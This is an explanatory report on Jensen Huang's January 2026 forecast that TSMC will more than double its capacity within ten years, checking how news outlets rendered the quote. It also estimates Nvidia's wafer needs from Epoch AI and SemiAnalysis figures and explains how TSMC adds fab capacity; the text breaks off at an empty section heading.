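# Jensen Huang's claim that TSMC must more than double its capacity to meet Nvidia's demand

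## What Huang said in Taipei, and the background to it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its largest customer is Nvidia, a Californian company that designs AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. On 31 January 2026, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that TSMC would probably increase its annual production capacity by much more than 100 percent over the next ten years. Within days, news outlets ran headlines saying that TSMC needed to double its output for Nvidia alone. Huang may have said something close to that as well, but the reports differ greatly on what exactly would double.

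### The dinner

Huang spoke outside the Brick Kiln (Juan Yao in Chinese), a traditional Taiwanese restaurant where he was hosting a dinner for Nvidia's suppliers. Local media call it the "trillion-dollar" dinner, after the combined market value of the guests' companies. It was his fourth there, according to *Jensen Huang celebrates AI chip production with Taiwan CEOs* (Bruyas, 2026). The guests included C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive; Young Liu of Foxconn, Nvidia's biggest server maker; and more than two dozen other executives. The dinner marked full production of Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's current AI system, while its successor, Vera Rubin, was just entering production. Huang told reporters that Grace Blackwell had pushed Nvidia and its suppliers "to the limit".

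He came out several times to greet fans, and late in the evening he gave an impromptu press conference in the rain. Reuters, in *Jensen Huang Schmoozes, Cajoles Taiwan Suppliers* (2026), reported him saying with a laugh that he needed "a lot of wafers", so 2026 would have to be a year of very hard work for TSMC. He predicted that over ten years "TSMC will likely increase their capacity by much more than 100%", which he called "a very substantial scale-up". He also said he was concerned about supplies of memory chips. Wei had just posed beside him for photographs, beaming, but answered no questions.

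TSMC neither confirmed nor corrected the figure that night. It was already expanding, and two weeks earlier had announced record spending of US$52 billion to US$56 billion for 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC plans record expenditure to meet AI demand*). Huang also had private chances to make his case. Two days before the dinner, he visited TSMC's founder, Morris Chang (Chen, Chang and Lei, 2026, *Jensen Huang can't stop smiling after Morris Chang dinner*). The night after the dinner, he spent nearly three hours dining with Wei and other TSMC leaders (Liu and Lei, 2026, *Jensen Huang wraps up Taiwan visit with TSMC dinner*).

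### Which words are Huang's

Huang certainly made the ten-year forecast. The broadcaster TaiwanPlus filmed him saying it in English, and Hung and Lin's transcript in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Hosts Dinner With Top Tech Leaders in Taipei* matches Reuters' text word for word, including "likely". In the forecast, Huang predicted what TSMC would do for all its customers together, without setting a condition or mentioning Nvidia. His request that TSMC work harder was about 2026.

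The claim about Nvidia alone is less well supported, because Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) only paraphrases it. In *AI demand could more than double TSMC capacity*, Chang, Chiang and Kao (2026) report that Huang was asked how many new fabs, or chip factories, TSMC might need. He replied that the expansion would be unprecedented, the largest infrastructure build-out of its kind in human history, and that Nvidia's demand alone would more than double. Earlier in the article, they describe this as Nvidia needing more than twice as many wafers in the coming years, so in their account the doubling refers to Nvidia's own orders.

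The *South China Morning Post* instead reported that Nvidia alone "could require" TSMC to more than double its total capacity within a decade. The newspaper was also paraphrasing Huang, and its wording is hedged. The blog climateerinvest reposted the opening of the report in *Nvidia CEO "Huang saying Nvidia alone could potentially require TSMC to more..."* (2026).

The strongest wording comes from UDN, a Taiwanese news outlet, in an English translation on the technology site Wccftech. Zuhair, in *TSMC Needs to Double Production Over the Next Decade*, quotes Huang as saying that TSMC's capacity "will have to double just to meet NVIDIA's demand". This version is presented as a direct quotation and does not include the "could".

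The first half of the quotation is plainly the forecast that TaiwanPlus filmed, so comparing the two helps show how far to trust the translation. "Will likely increase" became "may grow", "much more than 100%" lost its "much", and "very substantial scale-up" became "very significant scale expansion". Translation into Chinese and back preserved the gist but not the degree of certainty, so "will have to", in the second half, is poor evidence of how firmly Huang put it. (If he repeated himself in Mandarin for the local press, UDN may be closer to his words than this comparison suggests.) Chinese also often leaves the subject of a clause unstated, so a reporter or translator may have had to decide whether Nvidia's demand or TSMC's capacity would double.

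All three outlets link a doubling to Nvidia alone, so Huang very probably said something like that. It is less clear which doubling he meant. CNA reports the question he was answering and states the point twice in the same sense, which supports its account, but the other two outlets both understood him to mean TSMC's capacity.

Huang often uses the phrase about the largest build-out in history. He had used it about ten days before the dinner, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. AI Gossip (2026), an account on an investors' site, quotes him listing new chip plants, computer plants and "AI factories" (data centres), and saying that the world was a few hundred billion dollars into a build-out that would need trillions. TechSpot reports that in the same speech he described AI as a stack of layers, from energy at the bottom to applications at the top. ComSoc Techblog's *Nvidia CEO Huang* records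 that he used the phrase again on the American channel CNBC on 6 February, about spending on AI infrastructure in general. In the CNA and UDN versions, the phrase describes TSMC's expansion. Most likely either Huang or his listeners had narrowed a phrase he normally applies to all AI infrastructure.

News sites then reported the forecast with increasing certainty. On the night itself, Chen and Chen wrote in *Nvidia CEO tells TSMC to "work harder" as 2026 demand surges* that Huang had revealed a "10-year capacity doubling plan", though he was a customer making a prediction. Digital Today, a Korean site, cited Reuters and Bloomberg but dropped the word "likely". By 2 February, TechNode (2026), crediting the Chinese site IT Home, wrote that TSMC "will need to double" its capacity. Zuhair's headline used "needs to double", although in the article TSMC "plans" to expand. TweakTown's *TSMC needs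 to double production over the next 10 years* reprinted the Wccftech translation as Huang's direct speech. A week later, Frenette (2026) titled an article *TSMC Must Double Its Capacity to Meet Massive AI Demand*.

Some reports kept the hedge. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang warns TSMC needs to 'work very hard'* says Nvidia's demand "may force" a doubling, and Williams's *TSMC AI capacity* says it "could" do so. But the shift to "must" is easy to understand. Huang had complained of a shortage in 2026 and, at almost the same moment in his remarks, predicted growth by 2036. A headline that combines the two makes the growth sound like an obligation to Nvidia.

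### How TSMC makes Nvidia's chips

Nvidia designs its processors but owns no chip factories. It sends the finished designs to TSMC, which makes the chips for a fee. Since its founding in 1987, TSMC has not designed or sold chips under its own brand, so that it never competes with its customers. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to its annual report for that year.

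TSMC makes chips in factories called fabs, starting with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 12 inches (300 mm) across for advanced chips. From the customer's design, TSMC makes a set of masks, which work rather like stencils. Machines shine light through or off the masks to print the pattern on the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern into the surface and add or remove material. TSMC repeats this layer after layer, over months, until the wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. It then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Some dies have flaws and do not work, and the share that work is called the yield. AI processors are very large, so fewer of them fit on a wafer, and a single flaw wastes more silicon.

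Huang asked for wafers rather than chips because a fab can process a certain number of wafers a month, whatever the pattern on them, and a customer is limited by how many of those wafers it can get. TSMC measures its total capacity in 12-inch wafers, converting smaller ones by area, and that total is above 17 million a year.

Most of those wafers would be no use to Nvidia, however, because its accelerators need leading-edge process nodes, which in this report means N5 and newer. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a lower number means a newer generation with denser circuits. The numbers once corresponded to a physical dimension on the chip but are now little more than names. TSMC also reports that N3 was in its fourth year of volume production in 2025 and that N2 entered volume production that year. A16, which supplies power to the transistors from the back of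 the chip, comes next, and A14 is in development. Older nodes are still used for cars, household electronics and much else. Huang did not say whether the "capacity" in his forecast meant all of TSMC's fabs or only the advanced ones.

To serve as an AI accelerator, a working die must exchange data with memory very quickly. Ordinary memory chips, mounted elsewhere on the circuit board, are too far away and too slow. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. TSMC places these stacks beside the processor dies and joins everything on a shared base. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its method CoWoS. TSMC does not make the HBM itself. For instance, the Korean company SK Hynix exhibited an Nvidia GB300 containing SK Hynix HBM at the Computex trade fair in Taipei in June 2026, as a photograph in Taipei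 Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026) shows. Foxconn and other companies build the finished modules into servers.

Vera Rubin, a single system, comprises six different chips, and CNA reports Huang as saying that TSMC produces them. TSMC no longer does all of its work for Nvidia in Taiwan. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* describes Huang signing the first wafer of Blackwell processors made at TSMC's fab in Phoenix, Arizona.

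Huang sometimes talks about Nvidia's own "capacity". Nvidia has no fabs, so he must mean the supply it has arranged with other companies. As he left Taipei in June 2026, he told reporters that Nvidia had raised this capacity "by 2x for the second half" of the year, according to Taipei Times. In the January forecast, however, "their capacity" meant TSMC's.

### Why his word carries weight

Huang's prediction about TSMC is partly a prediction about Nvidia's own orders, which have become very large. In its accounts for 2025, TSMC lists two unnamed customers that each provided at least a tenth of its revenue. Customer A paid NT$726.97 billion (about US$23 billion), or 19 percent of the total, up from NT$352.27 billion and 12 percent in 2024. Customer B paid NT$645.18 billion, slightly more than the year before, but its share fell from 22 to 17 percent because TSMC's total revenue grew much faster.

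Taiwanese media take A to be Nvidia and B to be Apple. A *Taiwan News* report of 27 February, which user nl (2026) copied to the industry forum SemiWiki, identifies A as Nvidia because A is TSMC's largest customer and Huang had said in an interview that Nvidia now held that position. The identification therefore depends on Huang's word, but the payments fit it well. A's doubled in a year, as one would expect from the leading seller of AI chips, while B's grew by 3 percent, which is about what one would expect from a phone maker. If A is Nvidia, then Nvidia accounted for about 41 percent of the growth in TSMC's revenue between 2024 and 2025.

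Huang's relationship with TSMC dates back to when Nvidia was a struggling start-up. He repeatedly called TSMC's American office, got no reply, and finally wrote Morris Chang a long letter. Chang telephoned one evening, and Huang remembers thinking that Nvidia might not have to close after all. He told the story to the podcaster Lex Fridman during his June 2026 visit. 华尔街见闻's *黄仁勋谈中国 AI 公司* gives the conversation in Chinese.

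In the same conversation Huang openly described what he wants his public speeches in Taiwan to achieve. He said that for Nvidia to sell trillions of dollars' worth of computing equipment, the island's whole supply chain has to take part, and its companies will have to invest hundreds of billions. He uses his speeches to explain this to them, because they must first understand it, feel inspired by it and see what they stand to gain. He was talking about his Computex keynote, not the remarks in January. Still, because he gives speeches to get suppliers to invest, he is not a neutral forecaster of how much they will invest. Nvidia suffers if TSMC builds too little, while much of the cost of building too much falls on TSMC.

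Huang's record as a forecaster is mixed too, at least by Wei's account. After TSMC's shareholders' meeting on 4 June, Wei told journalists that AI had developed far faster than TSMC expected and that even Huang had not foreseen it, as 洪 (2026) reported in *魏哲家：連黃仁勳也「不知道」AI會快速爆發 台積電加速全力擴產*. Huang underestimated how fast AI would develop, so his error gives no reason to think the January forecast too high. But it suggests that Nvidia's order book, the best information anyone has about demand for AI chips, is a poor guide to demand over a period as long as ten years.

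The revenue figures also show how much the two readings of "Nvidia alone" differ. Nvidia accounts for 19 percent of TSMC's sales. Assuming for simplicity that wafers follow revenue, TSMC would need to produce 19 percent more if Nvidia's orders doubled and every other customer's stayed the same. For Nvidia alone to require a doubling of TSMC's output, as the *South China Morning Post* and UDN read the claim, its orders would have to grow to about six times their 2025 level. CNA's reading is much more modest, since the value of Nvidia's purchases had more than doubled in the previous year alone.

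## What a doubling means in wafers, revenue and growth rates

Revenue is only a rough guide to how much of TSMC's output Nvidia uses, because TSMC charges several times as much for its newest wafers as for its older ones. TSMC could double its total wafer capacity in ten years by growing only slightly faster than it did in the last ten. But Nvidia's wafer orders would have to grow at least about eighteenfold, and perhaps sixtyfold, to fill that much new capacity on their own.

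### How many accelerators come from one wafer

A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator contains two processor dies of roughly 800 mm² each, close to the largest pattern that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Dividing one area by the other gives 88 dies per wafer. But the wafer is round and the dies are rectangular, so some of those at the edge are incomplete. Engineers often allow for this with an approximation, in which d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of a die:

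dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second estimates the number of dies lost at the edge by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a die of 800 mm², the formula gives 88.4 minus 23.6, or about 65. The outermost few millimetres of a wafer are also unusable. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the materials used in AI chips, assumes an edge loss of 3 mm. This lowers the count to about 62.

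Not all of those dies work. If flaws land on the wafer at random, the share of dies with no flaw is e^(−DS), where D is the number of flaws per unit of area and S is the area of the die. With one flaw for every 20 cm² of silicon, the yield would be 95 percent for a 1 cm² phone processor but only 67 percent for an 8 cm² die. Nvidia can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts. Actual yields are trade secrets, but Epoch AI assumes 50 to 85 percent at advanced nodes, with larger dies towards the bottom of the range.

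Some good dies are then lost in packaging, because a failure at that step wastes the processor dies already attached. To estimate the wafers needed, Epoch AI therefore divides the number of accelerators by the product of the sets of dies per wafer, the die yield and the packaging yield. The 62 dies on a wafer make 31 pairs. With a packaging yield of 95 percent, one wafer produces between 15 and 25 Blackwell accelerators, depending on the die yield. At 20 per wafer, a million accelerators need 50,000 wafers.

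Nvidia's next generation of processors, Rubin, may need far more wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that TSMC could make about 700,000 extra Rubin processors in 2026 if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 437,000 N3 wafers, or only about six processors per wafer. It does not explain why the figure is so low. Poor early yields could account for part of it, but Rubin systems also contain CPUs and network switches made at N3, and the estimate probably includes wafers for some of those. At that rate, a million Rubin processors with their companion chips would take about 160,000 wafers.

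### How many wafers TSMC makes

TSMC's reported 2025 capacity of more than 17 million wafers covers everything from its newest fabs to one that still uses 6-inch wafers. The company shipped 15.0 million wafers that year, up from 12.9 million in 2024, according to its *2026 AGM Minutes* (2026). Utilisation was therefore at most 88 percent. Since Wei told analysts in January that capacity was very tight, the idle part must have been mainly at older nodes.

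TSMC does not publish the number of wafers it makes at each node, the figure that matters most for AI. Epoch AI estimates it from each node's share of wafer revenue, which TSMC does publish. In the fourth quarter of 2025, for example, N3 brought in 28 percent of wafer revenue, or about $8.0 billion. Epoch AI divides this by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer to get 400,000 wafers. It does the same for N5 at $17,500. For all of 2025, this gives 1.28 million N3 wafers and 2.17 million N5 wafers, a little over 3.4 million in total.

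The weak point is the wafer price, which TSMC negotiates privately with each customer. Epoch AI's range is $17,000 to $22,000 for N3 and $16,000 to $19,000 for N5. The total would be 3.9 million wafers with both prices at the bottom of their ranges and 3.2 million with both at the top. The method also uses one price all year, so a price increase during the year would inflate the wafer count. SemiAnalysis's own figures for N3 add up to about 1.19 million wafers for the year, 7 percent below Epoch AI's. The two estimates agree well for numbers that TSMC keeps secret, though both firms use some of the same public information.

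Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 percent of the world's leading-edge wafer supply for AI accelerators in 2025, although its *Methodology* puts the figure at about 10 percent. The figures differ mostly because of the assumed gap between TSMC making the dies and the finished accelerators shipping. Epoch AI gets 12 percent by assuming a gap of 16 weeks and so comparing the companies' use with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The 10 percent figure uses a gap of 10 weeks and a supply of about 3.8 million. In both cases, the four companies used about 0.4 million wafers. Epoch AI estimates that they spent $7.0 billion on logic wafers, which at its prices also comes to about 0.4 million.

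| In 2025 | Million 12-inch wafers |
|---|---|
| TSMC's capacity, all nodes | more than 17 |
| TSMC's shipments, all nodes | 15.0 |
| TSMC's N5 and N3 output (Epoch AI) | 3.4 |
| Wafers for AI accelerators, four designers (Epoch AI) | 0.4 |
| Wafers for Nvidia's accelerators (Epoch AI) | 0.28 |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia used 7.4 percent of supply. Much of the rest went into phones and computers. Apple probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined.

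### The last ten years and the next ten

A quantity that doubles in ten years grows by 7.2 percent a year, compounded. Huang gave no upper figure, but growth of 150 percent over the same period would require 9.6 percent a year, and growth of 200 percent, a tripling, would require 11.6 percent.

TSMC has grown almost this fast before. Its *Form 20-F* for 2015, a report to American regulators, gave its annual capacity as approximately 9 million wafers. The rise to more than 17 million in 2025 is about 90 percent, or 6.6 percent a year. Because TSMC rounded the 2015 figure, the true increase could be between about 80 and 100 percent. Doubling capacity over the next decade would therefore roughly repeat the last one, and the bold part of Huang's forecast is that growth will be "much more" than 100 percent. Even a doubling would be a bigger job this time, because TSMC would have to add 17 million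 wafers of annual capacity in ten years, compared with about 8 million in the last ten. Much of the new capacity would also be at nodes that are harder and more expensive to build for.

Shipments grew more slowly than capacity over the decade because TSMC was running nearly full in 2015 and had room to spare in 2025. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2015 records shipments of 8.76 million wafers, and by 2025 shipments had risen 71 percent. The 16 percent rise in shipments in 2025 alone overstates that year's growth in capacity. TSMC gives higher utilisation as one of the reasons its profit margin rose that year, so some of the extra wafers came from fabs that had been partly idle.

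If Huang meant only leading-edge capacity, his forecast was very cautious. Epoch AI's figures show TSMC's output of N5 and N3 wafers rising 53 percent, from 2.2 million in 2024 to 3.4 million in 2025. Better utilisation and higher prices may account for some of that increase, but at close to that pace, leading-edge output would double in about two years. None of this capacity existed in 2015, when N5 was still being defined. The total for all nodes is therefore a poor measure of how fast TSMC builds for its most demanding customers, because it counts a wafer of washing-machine chips from an old fab the same as a wafer of Rubin processors from a new one.

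### Why revenue grows faster than wafers

TSMC has published its own growth forecast, in dollars. In January 2026, two weeks before the dinner, Wei told analysts that TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, a nine- to tenfold increase. Nenni (2026) posted the transcript on a forum as *TSMC 2025 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference*. Wei expected TSMC's total revenue to grow by nearly 25 percent a year over the same period, which would roughly triple it to about $275 billion. Accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of revenue in 2025, or about $22 billion. At the forecast rate, they would bring in about half of TSMC's revenue by 2029.

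By October this looked too low. EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) quotes Wei on the accelerator growth rate: "It probably will be higher." He added that TSMC's measure leaves out server CPUs, which AI data centres also need in large numbers. TSMC also raised its forecast of total revenue growth in 2026 to 44 percent, from close to 30 percent in January, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Growth of 44 percent would bring revenue to about $176 billion, and TSMC would then need to grow only about 16 percent a year to reach $275 billion by 2029.

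These rates are compatible with 7.2 percent a year because TSMC's revenue can grow much faster than its wafer shipments. Between 2015 and 2025, its revenue rose 4.6-fold, from $26.6 billion to $122.4 billion, while its shipments rose only 1.7-fold. The rest of the growth came from revenue per wafer, which rose from about $3,000 to more than $8,100, mostly because of a shift towards newer nodes. In 2025, N5 and N3 made up 23 percent of the wafers TSMC shipped but 60 percent of its wafer revenue. On Epoch AI's figures, these wafers sold for about $18,400 on average, and wafers from older nodes for about $3,700. If TSMC replaced a million wafers of old capacity with a million wafers of N3, its revenue would rise by about $16 billion with no change in total capacity.

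The shift has continued, with N5, N3 and N2 together bringing in 69 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in October. Prices also rise within a node. Sohail reported on Wccftech that TSMC would raise the price of N3 by 15 percent. Packaging adds revenue without adding processor wafers, and TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, expects it to grow faster than the company as a whole.

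Dividing TSMC's forecast revenue growth by the growth in revenue per wafer gives a rough forecast of wafer output. Revenue per wafer grew by about 10 percent a year over the past decade, but by 17 percent in 2025. If it keeps growing by 10 percent, revenue growth of 25 percent a year requires about 13 percent more wafers each year. If it grows by 17 percent, TSMC needs only 7 percent more. Over ten years, 13 percent annual growth would multiply output by about three and a half, while 7 percent would double it. TSMC has made no forecast beyond 2029, and it could meet some of the growth by using its fabs more fully. Still, Huang's prediction is about what one gets by extending TSMC's own plans, so it may have added little to what Wei had already told investors.

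Nvidia's customers mostly buy computation, and their demand for it can grow a good deal faster than Nvidia's demand for wafers, because newer nodes are denser and designers also get more calculations out of each transistor, for instance by using less precise numbers where a model can tolerate them. However, SemiAnalysis's figure of about six Rubin processors per wafer suggests that newer systems use much more silicon for each accelerator, which would cancel some of the gain.

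Even very fast growth in AI accelerators may require relatively few wafers. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used about 0.18 million wafers in 2024. A nine- to tenfold increase by 2029, with no change in revenue per wafer, would bring this to about 1.7 million. That is 1.3 million more than in 2025, an increase equal to about 8 percent of TSMC's total capacity but nearly 40 percent of its leading-edge output.

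### Whether Nvidia alone could double TSMC's capacity

CNA interprets Huang's claim to mean that Nvidia's own orders will double. Based on Epoch AI's figure, that would require another 0.28 million wafers a year. This is less than 2 percent of TSMC's capacity and about 8 percent of its leading-edge output. TSMC added four times that many leading-edge wafers in 2025 alone.

Epoch AI's figure is certainly too low for everything that Nvidia buys, because it covers only accelerators. It leaves out the CPUs, network switches and network cards that surround them in a data centre, as well as Nvidia's gaming processors. Nvidia's payments to TSMC give an idea of how much is missing. TSMC's Customer A, probably Nvidia, paid it about $23 billion in 2025. At Epoch AI's prices, Nvidia's accelerator wafers cost about $5 billion and their packaging about $6 billion, which leaves roughly half of the payment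 unexplained.

The omitted chips probably account for most of the gap, but Epoch AI may also have undercounted accelerators. It estimates that the four designers spent $15.3 billion on wafers and packaging in 2025, while TSMC earned about $22 billion from accelerators. Companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft, must have paid for some of the difference, but they buy far fewer chips of their own design than the four designers do, so they may not explain all of it.

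The payment also sets an upper limit of about a million leading-edge wafers. Nvidia would have bought that many if it had spent all of the roughly $17 billion left after packaging on them, at $17,500 each. The true number is between 0.28 million and 1 million. Doubling the higher figure would take almost 30 percent more leading-edge output than TSMC had in 2025, so CNA's reading implies a modest increase for TSMC as a whole, but not necessarily for the fabs that Nvidia uses.

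The table is based on the *South China Morning Post* and UDN's reading of Huang's claim. It shows how much Nvidia's purchases would have to grow to require TSMC to double its capacity within ten years, if every other customer kept buying the same amount as in 2025.

| What Nvidia's extra orders would have to match | Nvidia's purchases in 2025 | Growth needed | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2025 revenue | $23 billion | 6.2-fold | 20% |
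| Leading-edge output (3.4 million wafers) | 1 million wafers | 4.4-fold | 16% |
| Leading-edge output (3.4 million wafers) | 0.28 million wafers | 13-fold | 29% |
| Total capacity (17 million wafers) | 1 million wafers | 18-fold | 34% |
| Total capacity (17 million wafers) | 0.28 million wafers | 62-fold | 51% |

The claim is quite plausible in terms of revenue. Growth of 20 percent a year is much slower than Nvidia's recent growth and well below the growth TSMC forecasts for accelerators. If Nvidia's payments to TSMC grew by 57 percent a year, in line with that forecast, they would reach the required level in about four years.

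For leading-edge wafers, the claim is plausible too, but it requires Nvidia to keep growing quickly for the whole decade. The 13-fold increase in the table is for Nvidia's accelerators alone. The four designers together, which used 0.4 million wafers, would need a nine- to tenfold increase, or 25 percent a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that their wafer use more than doubled in 2025, but one year of growth from a small base is weak evidence for what will happen over ten.

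The claim fails if it refers to TSMC's total capacity. The four designers would have to use more than forty times as many wafers as in 2025, and Nvidia alone would need an even larger increase unless its true purchases are near the upper limit. At 20 Blackwell accelerators per wafer, 17 million extra wafers would make 340 million accelerators a year, about one for every American. Even at six per wafer, they would make about 100 million. Huang cannot sensibly have meant total capacity. If he said that Nvidia alone would require TSMC to double, he was most likely thinking of revenue or the advanced fabs that serve Nvidia.

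The calculation also assumes that other customers' orders stay the same. If those orders grow, TSMC has to expand by more than Nvidia's demand requires. If they shrink, Nvidia can take over existing capacity, which SemiAnalysis expects to happen first.

### How AI is taking over N3

Until 2025, most N3 chips were for phones and personal computers. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a version of N5, but Rubin uses N3, and Google and Amazon are moving to N3 at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026. They expect the share to reach 86 percent in 2027, with almost nothing left for phones and CPUs outside AI. Their count is broader than Epoch AI's because it includes the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers as well as the accelerators.

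Sohail reports that N3 production had reached 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, or 2.1 million a year. Even if output rose no further, 86 percent of it would be 1.8 million wafers. That is more than four times what Epoch AI's designers used at all leading-edge nodes in 2025, and about as many as TSMC's January forecast seemed to imply for 2029. The broader count explains part of the difference, but the difference also supports Wei's view that the forecast was too low. The nine- to tenfold increase also looks less extreme, since AI as a whole could be almost halfway there by 2027.

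SemiAnalysis's projection is a model based on customers' plans, which could change. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts like this one to investors, and it published the projection in March 2026, before TSMC had announced all of its new N3 capacity. If TSMC makes more N3 wafers in 2027 than the model assumes, AI's share could be lower than projected even if the number used for AI rises. Some phone makers were going to move to N2 anyway, so the fall in their share is not all due to AI outbidding them.

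Still, the projection shows how Nvidia's orders can grow for a time without much new building. If AI's share of N3 rises from 60 to 86 percent, AI companies get 43 percent more wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity. Taking the remaining 14 percent of N3 would then give them only 16 percent more, and any growth beyond that has to come from new or converted fabs.

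## How TSMC adds capacity

TSMC takes two to three years to build a fab, so its record spending in 2026 will add few wafers before 2028. Until then, most of the extra wafers Huang asked for must come from existing or nearly finished fabs. TSMC is on course to double its leading-edge output by about 2028, but the plants it has announced would increase its total capacity by only about a fifth.

### From forecast to finished wafers

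Before building a fab, TSMC has to forecast demand several years ahead. It adds up what its customers expect to order and separately estimates how fast the whole market will grow. The customers' total tends to be too high, because rivals are often counting on the same sales. In July 2026 Wei told analysts that he believed each customer, but "all the truth together is not a truth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). TSMC therefore also questions the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centres and buy most of the AI chips. By October it was sending its own teams to American data-centre sites to check on construction and power supply (张, *台积电法说会*, which gives that month's call in Chinese).

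The long design time for chips helps TSMC plan, because it knows roughly what its customers will want to make well before they place firm orders. In the January transcript that Nenni posted, Wei says a customer needs two to three years to design a product for an advanced node, and one or two more to bring it into full production. For a completely new node such as A14, TSMC allows five to seven years to develop the technology, build the capacity and reach high volume.

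The next step is to find a site. TSMC prefers to put its newest node in Taiwan, where production engineers can work closely with its researchers, so it reserves land there. It also needs permits, water and a lot of electricity. Permits can take time even where the government wants the fab. Manufacturing Dive reported that TSMC was still applying in January 2026 for permits for its fourth Arizona fab and its first American packaging plant.

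Builders then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, the hall where the wafers are made. Its air must be almost free of dust, because one speck can ruin a die, and its floor must be very steady. Pipes bring in purified water, gases and chemicals. When the cleanroom is ready, engineers move in the machines, which TSMC orders far in advance, then connect and adjust them one by one.

Finally, TSMC has to qualify the fab, which means showing that it can make chips as well as an existing one. Engineers send test wafers through the whole line, look for flaws and adjust the machines until the yield is good enough. Customers also test the chips. Output then rises over many months as TSMC installs more machines and solves the remaining problems.

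After a fab's building is complete, the remaining steps can take more than a year. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by January 2026, but TSMC expects volume production only in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half later.

In January, Wei said that spending from the 2026 budget would contribute "almost none" to supply that year and "a little bit" in 2027. It was meant to provide wafers in 2028 and 2029, when he hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow. Two weeks later, Huang told reporters that he needed a lot of wafers in 2026, but no fab that TSMC started that year could have provided them in time.

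### Getting more from existing fabs

Wei said that for 2026 and 2027 TSMC would concentrate on productivity, or making more wafers with the machines it already had. A fab can do this by cutting the time machines spend idle or under repair, or by shortening individual steps. He said, for example, that TSMC's own use of AI had raised productivity in its fabs by 1 or 2 percent at no extra cost. A 1 percent gain across all of TSMC's capacity would be about 170,000 wafers a year, but Nvidia benefits only from gains at the nodes it uses. At N5 and N3, 1 percent of 2025 output was about 34,000 wafers.

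TSMC can get a larger increase in N3 capacity by converting N5 equipment, which it is doing in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. The two nodes are similar enough to share many machines, and the building, cleanroom and pipes are already there. TSMC has to add or modify some equipment and requalify the line, but it avoids most of the wait for a new fab.

However, each converted line reduces N5 capacity. An N3 wafer also needs more processing steps, so the line will probably make fewer wafers than before. Conversion thus increases the capacity available for Nvidia's Rubin, which uses N3, partly by reducing the capacity that makes Blackwell. It adds little or nothing to TSMC's total capacity and may slightly reduce it.

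TSMC also shares capacity among N3, N5 and N7, the generation before N5. Machines bought for one node can carry out some of the steps for another, so a fab with spare time can take work from a full one. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, called this flexibility "a very important advantage" in January. It works best when demand is uneven, as it was in 2026, when phone and PC makers faced rising component prices while AI companies wanted more chips than TSMC could make. If demand were strong at all three nodes, TSMC would have little spare machine time to share.

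TSMC gets some of the space by closing old fabs. In April, it announced that it would wind down Fab 2, which uses 6-inch wafers, and Fab 5, which uses 8-inch wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge products, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The closures help customers who are short of chips, though they will lower the total capacity that TSMC reports. The loss will be small because a 6-inch wafer has only a quarter of the area of a 12-inch one.

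### Why TSMC is building more N3 fabs

Wei told analysts in April that TSMC had not historically added capacity to a node once the node reached its planned size. The April plan to build new N3 fabs broke with that practice, more than three years after N3 entered volume production.

The old rule made sense because the most demanding customers soon moved to newer nodes. In January, the UBS analyst Sunny Lin noted that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production. A fab started after that might open just as orders were falling. New machines also delay higher profits. TSMC spreads the cost of each machine over several years in its accounts, and its profit margin on a node is generally very high once it has written off the full cost.

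N3 has not followed the usual pattern. Lin pointed out that its revenue was still rising in its fourth year, and Wei explained that a second and third wave of customers had joined the first. Phone makers came first, and later customers such as AI companies followed. TSMC also uses N3 to make the bottom layer of some HBM stacks. When an analyst asked which applications had justified the new fabs, Wei said AI and high-performance computing.

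By April, TSMC had planned N3 production at three new fabs, in Tainan, Arizona and Japan. TSMC can choose a fab's technology after construction has begun. In January, the Japanese fab was already being built, but Wei said that its technology would depend on customers' needs. He assigned it to N3 in April. In October he added another N3 fab in Tainan, which he expected to begin volume production in the first half of 2028.

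Both Tainan fabs are due to open less than two years after TSMC announced them. Either TSMC had already started work on them, or it now needs much less time to build a fab in Taiwan than the two to three years Wei gave. The first explanation is more likely for the earlier fab, which is due in the first half of 2027, barely a year after the announcement.

These fabs commit TSMC to N3 for a long time. The ones opening in 2028 will start production in the node's sixth year and will need several years of orders to pay for themselves. If Nvidia and its rivals left N3 sooner than expected, TSMC could convert the fabs to a newer node, as it is now doing with N5 capacity. But N2 uses a different kind of transistor, so converting to it would probably cost more.

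### The building programme

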